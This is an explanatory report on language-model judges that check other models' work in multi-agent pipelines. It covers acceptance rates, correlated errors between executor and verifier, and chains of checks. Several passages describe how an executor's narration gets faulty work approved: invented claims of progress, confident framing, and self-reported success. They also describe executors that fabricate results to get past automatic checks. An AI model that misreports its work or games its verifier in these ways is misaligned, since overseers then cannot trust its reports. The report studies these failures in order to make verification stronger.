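# Language-model judges as exploitable verifiers in multi-agent pipelines

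## How a language model comes to check another model's work

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to assess work rather than produce it. Researchers use judges to score open-ended answers. Companies also build them into products in which one model does a task and another decides whether to accept the result. If the judge accepts faulty work, that work moves on to the next step as approved, and there may be no further check.

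Multi-agent pipelines usually split a job among a few roles. A planner breaks the user's request into steps. An executor carries out a step, calling tools such as a database lookup or a payment function, and hands over the result. A verifier decides whether to accept it. The verifier can be a program, a person or a language model, and this report uses "judge" only for a language model in that role. The roles differ mostly in their instructions and access, so one model can fill several. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) pairs a solver with a verifier for mathematics problems, and in some of its set-ups the two share the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and differ only in their prompts.

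### A refund, and what the verifier reads

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online shop's support desk that handles refund requests, with seven tools and a written procedure. The executor must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount, and then reply using only claims that the record supports. If the order is not eligible, it must escalate instead. The payment tool, like a real one, will refund an order whose eligibility nobody has checked, so the executor can skip that check unless something else enforces the procedure.

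Each run leaves a trajectory, which consists of the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Some of this comes from the environment, such as the order record or the payment confirmation. The rest is narration, meaning everything the executor writes about its own work, from its reasoning to the closing message that the refund is complete. A verifier receives some part of the trajectory. It can check the shop's accounts only if it has a tool to query them, and its only information about what the customer or the shop wants is what somebody wrote down.

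If the executor skips the eligibility check but refunds the correct amount, its reply to the customer is word for word the same as in a correct run. A judge that reads only the request and the reply therefore cannot tell the two runs apart. In Mohammadi's results, a 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories that leave the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often. Without that comparison, the flags could easily be mistaken for partial detection. When the same model received every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

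The judge that saw every step still missed most invented promises. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi's script added one to the final reply, and the judge caught nine. In one run that it approved, the reply mentioned cancelling a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. These rates come from one simulated desk and small models, so they probably do not transfer, but the point about identical input applies to any judge that sees only the request and the reply.

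### How actual designs divide the work

In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), the planner also writes tests for every subtask, some as short Python programs and some as instructions in plain English. The executor receives its subtask and the outputs of earlier steps, but never the user's whole request. A subtask passes only if it passes every test. Otherwise the executor tries again, up to three times by default, and after that the planner makes a new plan.

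When a check is written in English, a judge applies it. The judge is the same model as the executor and has the same tools. It receives the task input, the requirement and the output, but not the executor's reasoning. The executor is told this in its prompt so that it includes anything the judge needs in its answer. At the refund desk, such a planner might write a program to compare the refund with the authorised amount, and use a judge to check whether the reply promises anything it should not.

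Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, made nearly the opposite choices. Their system, Paimon, simulates materials at the atomic level. A "critic committee" reviews each subtask, and every critic reads the executor's full history: the instruction, the tool calls and their outputs. Each critic votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. One Malicious vote fails the subtask. The work goes back with feedback if any critic votes Reject or if more than half vote Concern. The committee has two members, so a single Concern vote is only half and does not send the work back. Both critics are GPT-5 models, and they check executors that run on the smaller GPT-5-mini. A committee like this at the refund desk would see the list of tool calls and could notice that the eligibility check is missing.

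Commercial products vary in the same respects. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, a user can set a goal, and after each turn a small, fast model reads the conversation and judges whether the executor has met it. This model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the executor has brought into the conversation. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a stronger arrangement, also at Anthropic, in which the grader uses the same model and tools as the writer but starts from a fresh context without the writer's reasoning. In its example, the grader opens every web page that a research brief cites and searches for the quoted words. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a design with no separate judge, in which the working agent checks its own work against tests, logs and files before it marks a goal complete.

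### Why designers add a judge

One reason to have a language model check another model's work is that many tasks have no test that a program could run. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) recommends a separate grader for questions such as whether copy matches a brand's voice. The planner's choice of checks in Xu and colleagues' system reflects the same constraint. It wrote about 14 Python checks per task for a set of hard programming problems, but for questions about news articles it wrote a Python check for roughly one task in four and relied on about seven checks written in English per task.

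Another reason is that executors are poor critics of their own work. An engineer at Anthropic, describing a system that builds whole applications over several hours, found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would call it mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient, but tuning it to be sceptical was far easier than making the executor critical of its own output. The tuning took several rounds. In early runs the evaluator identified real problems, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work.

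Both reasons rest on a common belief that checking is easier than doing. This is plainly true for some tasks. Solving a Sudoku takes search, while checking a completed grid takes only a pass over the rows, columns and boxes. The belief is less justified when there is no mechanical way to check the work, because the checker may need the same insight that the executor lacked.

Xu and colleagues give an example from olympiad mathematics. The problem asks whether some real number x is never a solution of (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The executor rearranged the equation to give a as a fraction, saw that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both numbers as answers. But the numerator is also zero at −2, so −2 is a solution for every a, the opposite of what the problem asks for. The generic judge in a comparison system approved this answer. In Xu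 and colleagues' own system, the executor made the same mistake, and a short program that the planner had written caught it.

### Acceptance rates, precision and verifier gain

Two rates describe how a verifier treats the work of a given executor. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct results that the verifier approves. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong results that it approves; most papers call this the false positive rate. Precision is the share of approved results that are correct. If p is the share of all the executor's results that are correct, then:

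precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as precision minus p. It measures how much more often approved outputs are correct than unfiltered ones, and it is also the most a user can gain by having the executor retry until the judge accepts.

If an executor is right 70% of the time and a judge approves 90% of correct work, then out of 1,000 results, 700 are correct and the judge approves 630 of those. If the judge also approves 30% of the 300 wrong results, another 90 go through, so 630 of the 720 approved results are correct. This precision of 87.5% is 17.5 points above the executor's accuracy. If the judge instead approves 70% of the wrong results, 210 go through and precision falls to 630 out of 840, or 75%, which is a gain of 5 points. Correct work is approved at the same rate in both cases, but one in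 four approved results that reach the user is wrong in the second case, compared with one in eight in the first.

Before any judging, the odds that a result is correct are 7 to 3. Approval multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 3 for the strict judge and about 1.3 for the lenient one. When t equals f, the multiplier is 1 and approval gives no information about whether a result is correct, however high or low the two rates are. One rate alone is therefore very little evidence of a judge's usefulness. In Mohammadi's tests, a smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs, which would look excellent on its own, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones.

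Xu and colleagues report 71.62% false positives for the generic judge on the hard programming problems. The system with that judge solved 28.38% of them. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the 71.62% is almost certainly a share of all tasks, not of the wrong results. On that reading, the generic judge approved every wrong solution that the system finally delivered. Retries contribute to this, because rejected work is attempted again and the failures that remain are disproportionately ones the judge passed. On the same reading, the planner's own checks approved about two-fifths of the wrong solutions and rejected about half of the correct ones.

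Precision can also stay low while a judge is helping. Park and colleagues collected simulation scripts only after a committee of critics had approved them. For a thermal-conductivity task, 95% of the approved scripts were right, against 72% without the committee. For a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, 34% were right with the committee and 19% without it, so about two-thirds of the approved scripts were still wrong. Because the critics send back feedback as well as verdicts, these improvements come from both repairing scripts and filtering them. Lu and colleagues' definitions apply to an executor and a verifier together, and the measured gains depend heavily on which two are paired.

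### How wrong work gets approved

Two of the main ways wrong work passes a judge are confident framing and self-reported success. In the first, the executor describes a flawed refund in an assured, orderly way, and the tone sways the judge's verdict. In the second, the executor writes that it has confirmed eligibility, and the judge accepts this even though the trajectory contains no call to the eligibility tool. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning, while keeping its actions and observations fixed, raised the false positive rates of leading judges by up to 90%.

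The remaining route is a shared blind spot, which involves no persuasion. The executor misreads the clause on restocking fees, and a judge trained on much the same data misreads it in the same way. The olympiad example may be a case of this, since the generic judge ran on the same model as the executor. But that judge also had only the context of a single step, and one example is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

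The routes need different remedies. Hiding the executor's reasoning, as Nowicki and Bhat do, removes some of the material for framing and self-report, but it doesn't address a blind spot that the grader shares, and their grader is the same model as the writer. Park and colleagues use a grader that is stronger than the executor but from the same developer's line, and they let it read everything.

A judge can also approve the wrong thing without making an error, because it compares the work with a stated check that only approximates what the user wanted. A wrong approval can therefore come from a judge that misapplies the check or from a check that doesn't fully capture the user's wishes. If the check at the refund desk covers only whether the customer received the correct amount, a judge that applies it correctly will approve a refund that skipped the eligibility step.

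In Nowicki and Bhat's research brief, the task asked for the finances of a named company, but the grader's rubric required a figure cited to the company's annual or quarterly report. The writer's second draft cited a press release filed with the US securities regulator, and the grader sent it back. That draft would have passed under the wording of the task alone. Nowicki and Bhat also warn that a grader approves everything by default, and that a loosely worded rubric lets it confirm that a paragraph exists without opening a source.

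A better judge only makes the verdict match the check more closely. With Python checks, the two match almost completely, because a program returns the same verdict every time. Yet wrong solutions still got through Xu and colleagues' programming checks, where a solution had to pass every Python test the planner wrote for it, so the tests were missing something. Who writes the check also matters. In Anthropic's application-building system, the executor proposes how the evaluator should verify its work and the two negotiate until they agree, so the executor helps decide how its own work is checked.

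None of these failures requires an executor that intends to deceive. Mohammadi's faults came from a script, and the olympiad error was a slip in algebra. An executor that writes confidently about everything, right or wrong, will get more of its wrong work past a judge that responds to confidence, even if it isn't trying to. Park and colleagues reserve their Malicious vote for an executor that recognises its failure and fabricates results to get past the automatic checks, so a critic casting that vote has to judge what the executor knew. The false acceptance rate doesn't require that judgment, because it counts the wrong results that a verifier approved, however they came about.

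## What the mathematics of shared errors predicts

A verifier can catch an executor's mistakes only where it does not make the same ones. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in a method called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s engineers were using pairs of programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

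### Programs written apart that failed together

The arithmetic works only if the failures are unrelated. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this statistically. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the project, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

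Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes, since an earlier project had exposed its ambiguities. Shared education did not explain the coinciding failures either, because they occurred across both universities. About half of all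 the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation they offered is that ordinary testing removes the faults unique to one program and leaves the common ones.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The main error was again geometric. Two of the conditions concern the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the vendor did not remove the overlap. Of the 158 pairs from different agent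 systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy improved reliability on average in both experiments. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs were about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, although some trios did worse than some individual programs. In Ron and colleagues' data, voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. Voting removed the unusual failures but left the shared ones, and the worst trios still failed on 419 cases.

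### Why isolation is not enough

A paper from the year before Knight and Leveson's had already given a reason to expect their result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programmers who might take on a job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random, working in complete isolation, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

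E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E stands for an average over inputs and Var for the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term on the right is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't influence each other, but seeing one land tails is evidence for the 60% condition. In the same way, one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard.

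A small excess like this can greatly increase the number of programs needed when the target is strict. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, and asked how many programs a majority vote would need to fail less than once in a billion inputs. The answer is five if programs fail independently and seventeen under their model. They had no data on the true spread, so the seventeen is only an illustration. Adding programs can also make a system worse in their model, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on any input where more than half of all programmers would fail.

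Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, where one team may find easier what the other finds hard. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the variance in the original model becomes a covariance, which can be positive or negative. This version applies directly to an executor and a verifier, since they do different jobs and don't necessarily struggle with the same tasks.

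### The covariance identity

Let e(x) be the chance that the executor gets task x wrong, and let a(x) be the chance that the verifier approves the result when it has. Task x then produces wrong work that the verifier approves with probability e(x)a(x). Averaged over tasks,

P(wrong and approved) = E[e·a] = E[e]·E[a] + Cov(e, a)

The covariance, Cov(e, a), is by definition the average of the product of e and a minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the verifier tends to be lenient on the tasks where the executor tends to fail. The identity is exact and holds regardless of how either model works.

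Suppose the refund desk handles two equally common kinds of request, plain returns and returns with a restocking fee. The executor gets 10% of the plain returns and 50% of the restocking-fee returns wrong. The judge approves 10% of the errors on plain returns and 70% of the errors on restocking-fee returns. Averaged over the two kinds, the error rate e is 0.3 and the rate of approving errors a is 0.4. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that 12% of all requests end in an approved mistake. The true figure is the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.7, which is 18%, and the six-point difference is the covariance of e and a.

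The false acceptance rate is 18% divided by 30%, or 60%. This is well above 40%, the average of *a* over the two kinds of request, because five out of six of the executor's errors involve restocking fees, where the judge misses more errors.

The same judge catches a larger share of mistakes when the executor has the opposite profile, wrong on 50% of plain returns and 10% of the others. This executor is also right 70% of the time overall, but only 6% of requests now end in an approved mistake, and the false acceptance rate drops to 20%. If the judge approves all correct work, about 80% of what it approves from the original executor is correct, compared with 92% from the second. The verifier gain is 9.5 points with the original executor and 22 with the second, even though the judge is the same and the executors are equally accurate. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of error, this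 judge would have a false acceptance rate of 40%, which is wrong for both pairings.

So a judge's false acceptance rate depends on the executor. To know how a judge will perform in a pipeline, one has to measure it on the errors of that pipeline's executor. Another model's wrong answers to the same tasks may not be good enough, because two executors can get the same task wrong in different ways, one easier to spot than the other. The own-error effect, a judge's extra leniency towards wrong answers it produced itself, is a difference of this kind.

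### When the covariance is negative

The covariance is negative when the verifier is strictest on the tasks where the executor is weakest. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, found an example among human checkers by applying the same mathematics to two ways of finding faults in one program. Their data came from an experiment in which 27 students read the code of two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults, and another 36 ran functional tests on the same programs.

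In one of the programs, 44% of readers and 49% of testers missed the average fault. If their misses were independent, one reader and one tester working on the same program would both miss 21.7% of faults. Combining the miss rates fault by fault gives 17.9%, because the two groups had different weaknesses. Across both programs, readers missed 70% of the faults in code that used a particular kind of route label, while testers missed 29% of them. Testers missed more of the remaining faults than readers did. In the first program, two readers would both miss 25.3% of faults, compared with 19.4% under independence, so a second reader would have helped less than a tester. In the other program, the covariance between reader and tester miss rates was slightly positive, and a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9% of faults, compared with 19.4% under independence. These joint figures are calculated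 from separate groups and only sixteen faults, so their sizes deserve little weight, but they show that the covariance can be positive or negative even for the same two methods.

The same paper proves that if two methods are equally good when applied twice, using one of each is at least as good as repeating either. If one method is much worse than the other, this no longer follows, and repeating the better one may be better.

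A negative covariance seems unlikely when the judge runs on the same model as the executor. If the judge approves wrong work mainly on the tasks it would get wrong itself, then e and a rise and fall together, which is close to Eckhardt and Lee's original case. A program that recomputes the refund from the order record is more likely to produce a negative covariance, because its arithmetic doesn't depend on the wording of the restocking clause that confused the executor. These are only plausibility arguments, though, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in their 2001 review that the amount of dependence in a given system has to be measured.

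### Adding more checks

A designer who distrusts one judge might require several to approve. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calculates the effect when the checks are independent, meaning that, given whether an answer is correct, one verdict on it carries no information about the next. Each further approval then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by t/f, just as the first does. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises linearly with the number of checks, and the chance that an approved answer is wrong shrinks exponentially.

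In Aksu's example, the executor is right 55% of the time, and each check approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Precision rises to 83.0% after one check, 95.1% after two and 99.92% after five. However, only about a third of correct answers pass all five checks, and the executor has to keep producing candidates until one passes.

According to Aksu, this fails when checks reread the same evidence. Such checks add little, and no series of them can do better than the best single decision the evidence allows. At the refund desk, ten judges that see only the request and the reply will miss a skipped eligibility check just as one does. Aksu leaves open what happens when checks partly overlap.

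Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, offers a simple theory of that middle ground. Han, an independent researcher, gives every wrong answer its own acceptance rate, α, which is the chance that any one check approves it. A clumsy error might have an α near 0 and a convincing one an α near 1. Nobody observes α directly, and a designer who measures the judge once sees only its average. Given α, the checks are independent, so a wrong answer passes k of them with probability α^k. If correct answers always pass and a share p of the executor's answers is correct, then precision after k checks (Han calls it reliability) is

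p / (p + (1 − p)·E[α^k])

where the average now runs over the executor's wrong answers. Under independence every wrong answer has the same α, and E[α^k] is just the false acceptance rate raised to the power k. Otherwise it is larger. For two checks, the difference is the variance of α, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

Han expresses the spread of α as a correlation, ρ, between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. ρ equals the variance of α divided by f(1 − f), where f is the average acceptance rate. When ρ = 0, all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, and when ρ = 1, each one either always passes or never does, so a second check catches nothing the first one missed.

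In Han's main example, half of the answers are correct, a single check approves 30% of wrong ones, and ρ is 0.3. The acceptance rates follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The table tracks 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers through five checks, using Han's formulas.

| Check | Share of remaining wrong answers that pass | Wrong answers left | Precision | Wrong answers left if independent | Precision if independent |
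|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 76.9% | 300 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 153 | 86.7% | 90 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 95 | 91.3% | 27 | 97.4% |
| 4 | 69% | 66 | 93.8% | 8 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 95.3% | 2 | 99.8% |

The judge is the same at every step, but the errors it checks change. The first check removes mostly obvious mistakes, so the errors that reach the second are more convincing, and the judge approves about half of them. By the fifth check, it approves nearly three in four of the errors that remain. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing has much the same effect, removing idiosyncratic faults and leaving the common ones.

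After five checks, a designer who assumed that the checks err independently expects about 2 wrong answers in every 1,000 approved, but there are actually 47. The two calculations give exactly the same result for one check, so a single check doesn't reveal the problem.

Adding more checks reduces errors slowly. In this example, the chance of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to the number of checks raised to the power −1.6, so doubling the number of checks cuts the remaining errors to about a third. If the checks' errors were independent, one extra check would achieve the same reduction. Under Han's formula, reaching a precision of 99.9% would take more than 60 checks, compared with six under independence.

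### The blind-spot ceiling

In the example above, precision slowly approaches 100%. It stops short of that if the judge has a blind spot, a kind of error that it approves every time. Suppose 10% of the executor's errors are of this kind and half of its answers are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 correct ones and 50 wrong ones would remain even if repeated checks removed every other error, so precision can't rise above 500/550, or about 91%. This ceiling also depends on how often the executor is right. With the same blind spot, an executor that is right 70% of the time could reach about 96%, and one that is right 20% of the time could reach only about 71%.

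It is hard to tell from data whether a ceiling exists. Han simulated one judge that always approves a tenth of the errors and another that approves that tenth 97% of the time. The two looked almost identical with five verdicts on each answer, and it took about 50 verdicts to separate them. The second judge has no ceiling in theory, but the difference may not matter much in practice, since an error that passes 97% of the time has a better than even chance of surviving 20 checks. Voting panels have a similar limit, which researchers describe as a small number of effective votes.

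### When another check does harm

So far, correct answers have always passed. Real judges also reject some correct work, and they may do so repeatedly if, for example, the code is sound but written in an unusual style. Han therefore gives each correct answer its own acceptance rate too. In the example, correct answers pass a check 67% of the time on average, and wrong answers behave as before. Precision rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 77.1% after eight and 62.3% after twenty.

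The reason lies in which answers remain at each check. At the fifth, the remaining correct answers pass 75.0% of the time and the remaining wrong ones 74.2%, so the check still helps a little. At the sixth, the rates are 76.5% and 77.7%, so that check and every later one increase the share of wrong answers. A designer who looked only at the average pass rates, 67% for correct answers and 30% for wrong ones, would think the judge was useful and see no reason to stop adding checks.

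Letting the executor retry doesn't seem to make this matter less, though Han suggests it does because a rejected correct answer then only requires another attempt. If each retry is a fresh draw from the same executor, the answer that finally passes every check is correct exactly as often as the formula gives for answers that pass.

Whether real judges reach this point, and after how many checks, is unknown. It depends on how many correct answers the judge approves almost every time, compared with how many wrong ones. Han chose the example to show that the reversal can happen, and it has many more of these wrong answers relative to its averages.

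### Measuring a judge on its own executor's errors

Estimating the correlation takes little work. Han's procedure collects the executor's wrong answers to tasks with known answers, then has the judge assess each one at least twice, with some randomness in its sampling so that the verdicts can differ. Suppose the judge approves 30% of the wrong answers on a single reading and 15.3% on both of two readings. If the verdicts were independent, it would approve 9% both times. The excess of 6.3 percentage points, divided by 0.3 × 0.7, gives a correlation of 0.3, the value in the table.

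Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation but provide little information about long chains. A designer who plans to use five checks needs at least five verdicts on each wrong answer to estimate directly how many errors will survive all five. With fewer, the designer has to rely on an assumed curve. A second judge should also be tested on the errors that the first one approves, because its false acceptance rate on a fresh sample could be very low even if it catches few of those errors.

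Han tested the procedure only on simulated data. The model, fitted to eight verdicts per answer, predicted a precision of 95.4% after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. This is good evidence that the estimation works when the model is right. But the simulated answers followed the same kind of curve that the model assumes, so the test can't show that real executors' errors follow it too.

The model's main simplification is to assume that every check accepts a given wrong answer at the same rate, α. This suits repeated verdicts from one judge, or verdicts from several judges that share their blind spots. It fits poorly when the checks differ in kind, as with a language model followed by a database query, because a wrong answer that passes one may have no chance of passing the other. Han recommends varying the checks in this way, using other model families, tools or sources of evidence,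 and acknowledges that a full treatment would need a separate acceptance rate for each check. The covariance identity supports this recommendation better than Han's formulas for chains do, because it holds for any pair of checks.

Han knew of no one who had measured this correlation for a chain of checks on a real executor's errors. Measuring it requires only tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code with unit tests or mathematics problems with numerical solutions.

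## Experiments that change only how the work is described

Han's model gives every wrong answer a fixed chance of passing the judge, but that chance can depend on how the executor describes the work as well as on the work itself. To measure the effect of the description, researchers take a finished run and rewrite only the description, keeping every action and everything the environment returned. The outcome is unchanged, so the correct verdict is too. If the judge's verdicts change by more than its ordinary randomness would explain, the new description caused the change.

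### Invented progress and confident tone

*Gaming the Judge* applied this design to 800 recorded runs of web-browsing agents on 659 tasks, such as booking a room or finding a product. Nine models served as judges. Each read the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

In a pilot, two agents running on GPT-5-mini attempted 50 tasks. One was told to report problems as they arose, and the other was told to sound confident and treat problems as minor. They succeeded about equally often, but the judges GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, respectively. An instruction about tone can also change what an agent does, so the pilot doesn't isolate the effect of the narration. The main experiment avoided this problem by having Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning after the runs had finished.

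One task asked for a hotel package in Beppu starting on 30 March. The agent clicked on 31 March, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed the run for that reason. In the rewritten version, the agent claimed in its reasoning that it had selected 30 March and that the site had confirmed the date. The same judge passed this version, although the record still included the click on 31 March.

Invented progress of this kind did the most damage of the five types of rewriting, raising the false acceptance rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points, while a more deliberate tone had little effect. The remaining two types blamed imaginary faults in the website or quietly redefined the task.

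The table covers four of the judges. The last two columns show how many points the false acceptance rate rose because of invented progress, first with the standard instructions and then with a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly.

| Judge | Correct runs approved | Failed runs approved, original reasoning | Rise with invented progress | Rise when warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 6% | 7.5 | 3 |
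| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 16% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 29% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 42% | 36 | 32 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 29.2% to 56.5%, an increase of 27.3 points, or 94% in relative terms. Relative figures can mislead because they are largest for judges with low starting rates. When the rewriting blamed the website, o4-mini's rate rose by 117%, but only to about 14%.

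The published rates imply that 440 of the 800 runs succeeded and 360 failed. GPT-4o approved 105 of the failed runs with their original reasoning and about 203 when the reasoning described invented progress. If the successful runs keep their original reasoning, GPT-4o's precision falls from 79% to about 66%, and the verifier gain falls from 24 points to between 11 and 12.

A judge's performance on ordinary runs did not predict this weakness. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct runs approved, yet invented claims of progress affected GPT-4o far more. Difficulty reading screenshots explains at most part of the effect. When written captions replaced the images, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate still rose by 17.5 percentage points.

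GPT-5 decided whether 500 of the 800 runs had succeeded. One person checked its labels on 50 tasks and agreed with all of them. But the scores published for two other models on the same tasks imply that only two or four of those runs succeeded, so the check barely tested how well GPT-5 recognises success. Labelling errors would probably distort the starting rates more than the rises, since the experiment compares each run with itself. The judges' age is a bigger reason for caution. They date from 2024 and 2025, and o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which interpret images better, were among the hardest to mislead. Judges released since then may be even harder to mislead.

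### Warnings, rubrics and repeated verdicts

The warning helped every judge in the table, but Pixtral-12B only slightly. *Gaming the Judge* also tested a rubric: the judge first lists the key points a successful run must satisfy, then checks each one. The rubric helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. Several judges still had rises of ten points or more under either remedy.

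Another attempt gave the judges more computing time. With invented progress, the reported increase for GPT-4o fell from nearly 93% with a majority vote over four verdicts to about 84% with 32 verdicts. These must also be relative figures, since a judge that already accepts 29% of failed runs cannot accept another 93 percentage points. On that reading, the increase fell from about 27 points with four verdicts to between 24 and 25 with 32. Every verdict rests on the same false statement, so the errors are correlated in the way Han describes. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat more, and its increase fell from about 36% to 22% as its reasoning allowance grew eightfold.

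A strong warning, or removing the agent's reasoning, cut the share of verdicts that flipped by as much as 30% to 40%, but the judges also approved 10 to 20 points fewer of the runs that had succeeded. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these remedies mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress. A rough calculation for GPT-4o fits this conclusion. If the warning lowered its rate of correct approvals by 15 points and did not change its verdicts on unaltered failures, the ratio t/f would be about 1.6 with or without the warning.

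### What a judge loses without the narration

Hiding all narration, as some of the designs described earlier do, prevents false narration from misleading judges but also removes true information. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the original, honest reasoning from the runs, o4-mini's approval rate for successful runs fell by about 13 percentage points. Other judges also approved fewer successful runs, and precision barely improved. The likely reason is that a list of clicks is hard to interpret without the agent's explanation of what each click was for.

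Honest narration also helps a judge to reject bad work. In one failed run, an agent was searching for cruises through the Suez Canal and noted in its reasoning, page after page, that the contents were irrelevant. The rewritten reasoning described the same clicks as a thorough search that had established there were no such cruises. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rejected the original version but accepted the absence of results as a valid answer in the rewritten one. The rewriting removed true admissions and added a misleading account, so the measured rise combines the two effects.

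The case for hiding an agent's narration from the judge depends on what other evidence the judge has. A judge that can open the cited web pages loses little when it doesn't see the writer's reasoning. One that has only clicks and screenshots loses more, and may do better if it sees the narration and has some way to check the narration's claims against the record.

### Hedged and assertive answers

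Earlier work on single answers suggests that judges penalise doubt more than they reward confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases of certainty or doubt to answers without changing whether they were correct. Five judges, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then marked the answers. One test also gave them a reference answer.

When GPT-4's answers contained no expressions of doubt or certainty, the smallest judge, Llama-3-8B, approved 95% of the correct ones and 53% of the wrong ones. Expressions of doubt lowered these rates to 48% and 13%, and expressions of certainty lowered them to 90% and 38%. Phrasing affected the larger Llama-3-70B much less, with expressions of doubt lowering its approval of correct answers only from 95% to 92%. Human judges went by correctness and ignored the phrasing.

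The effect of this bias depends on which answers the executor hedges. If it hedges its wrong answers and states the right ones plainly, the bias helps, and Llama-3-8B would approve 95% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. If it hedges its right answers and states the wrong ones plainly, the same judge would approve 48% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones, making its approval slight evidence that an answer is wrong. A bias against hedged answers is therefore most harmful when executors are poor at recognizing their own errors.

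*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar penalty on a task with no reference answer. Seven models scored job-interview answers on a five-point scale, and each answer came in a confident and a hedged version with the same content. The confident versions averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. (The abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the gap as a share of the hedged score.) This is weaker evidence of error than a changed verdict on a factual answer, because a model might reasonably consider manner when scoring an interview.

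### Steps missing from the reasoning

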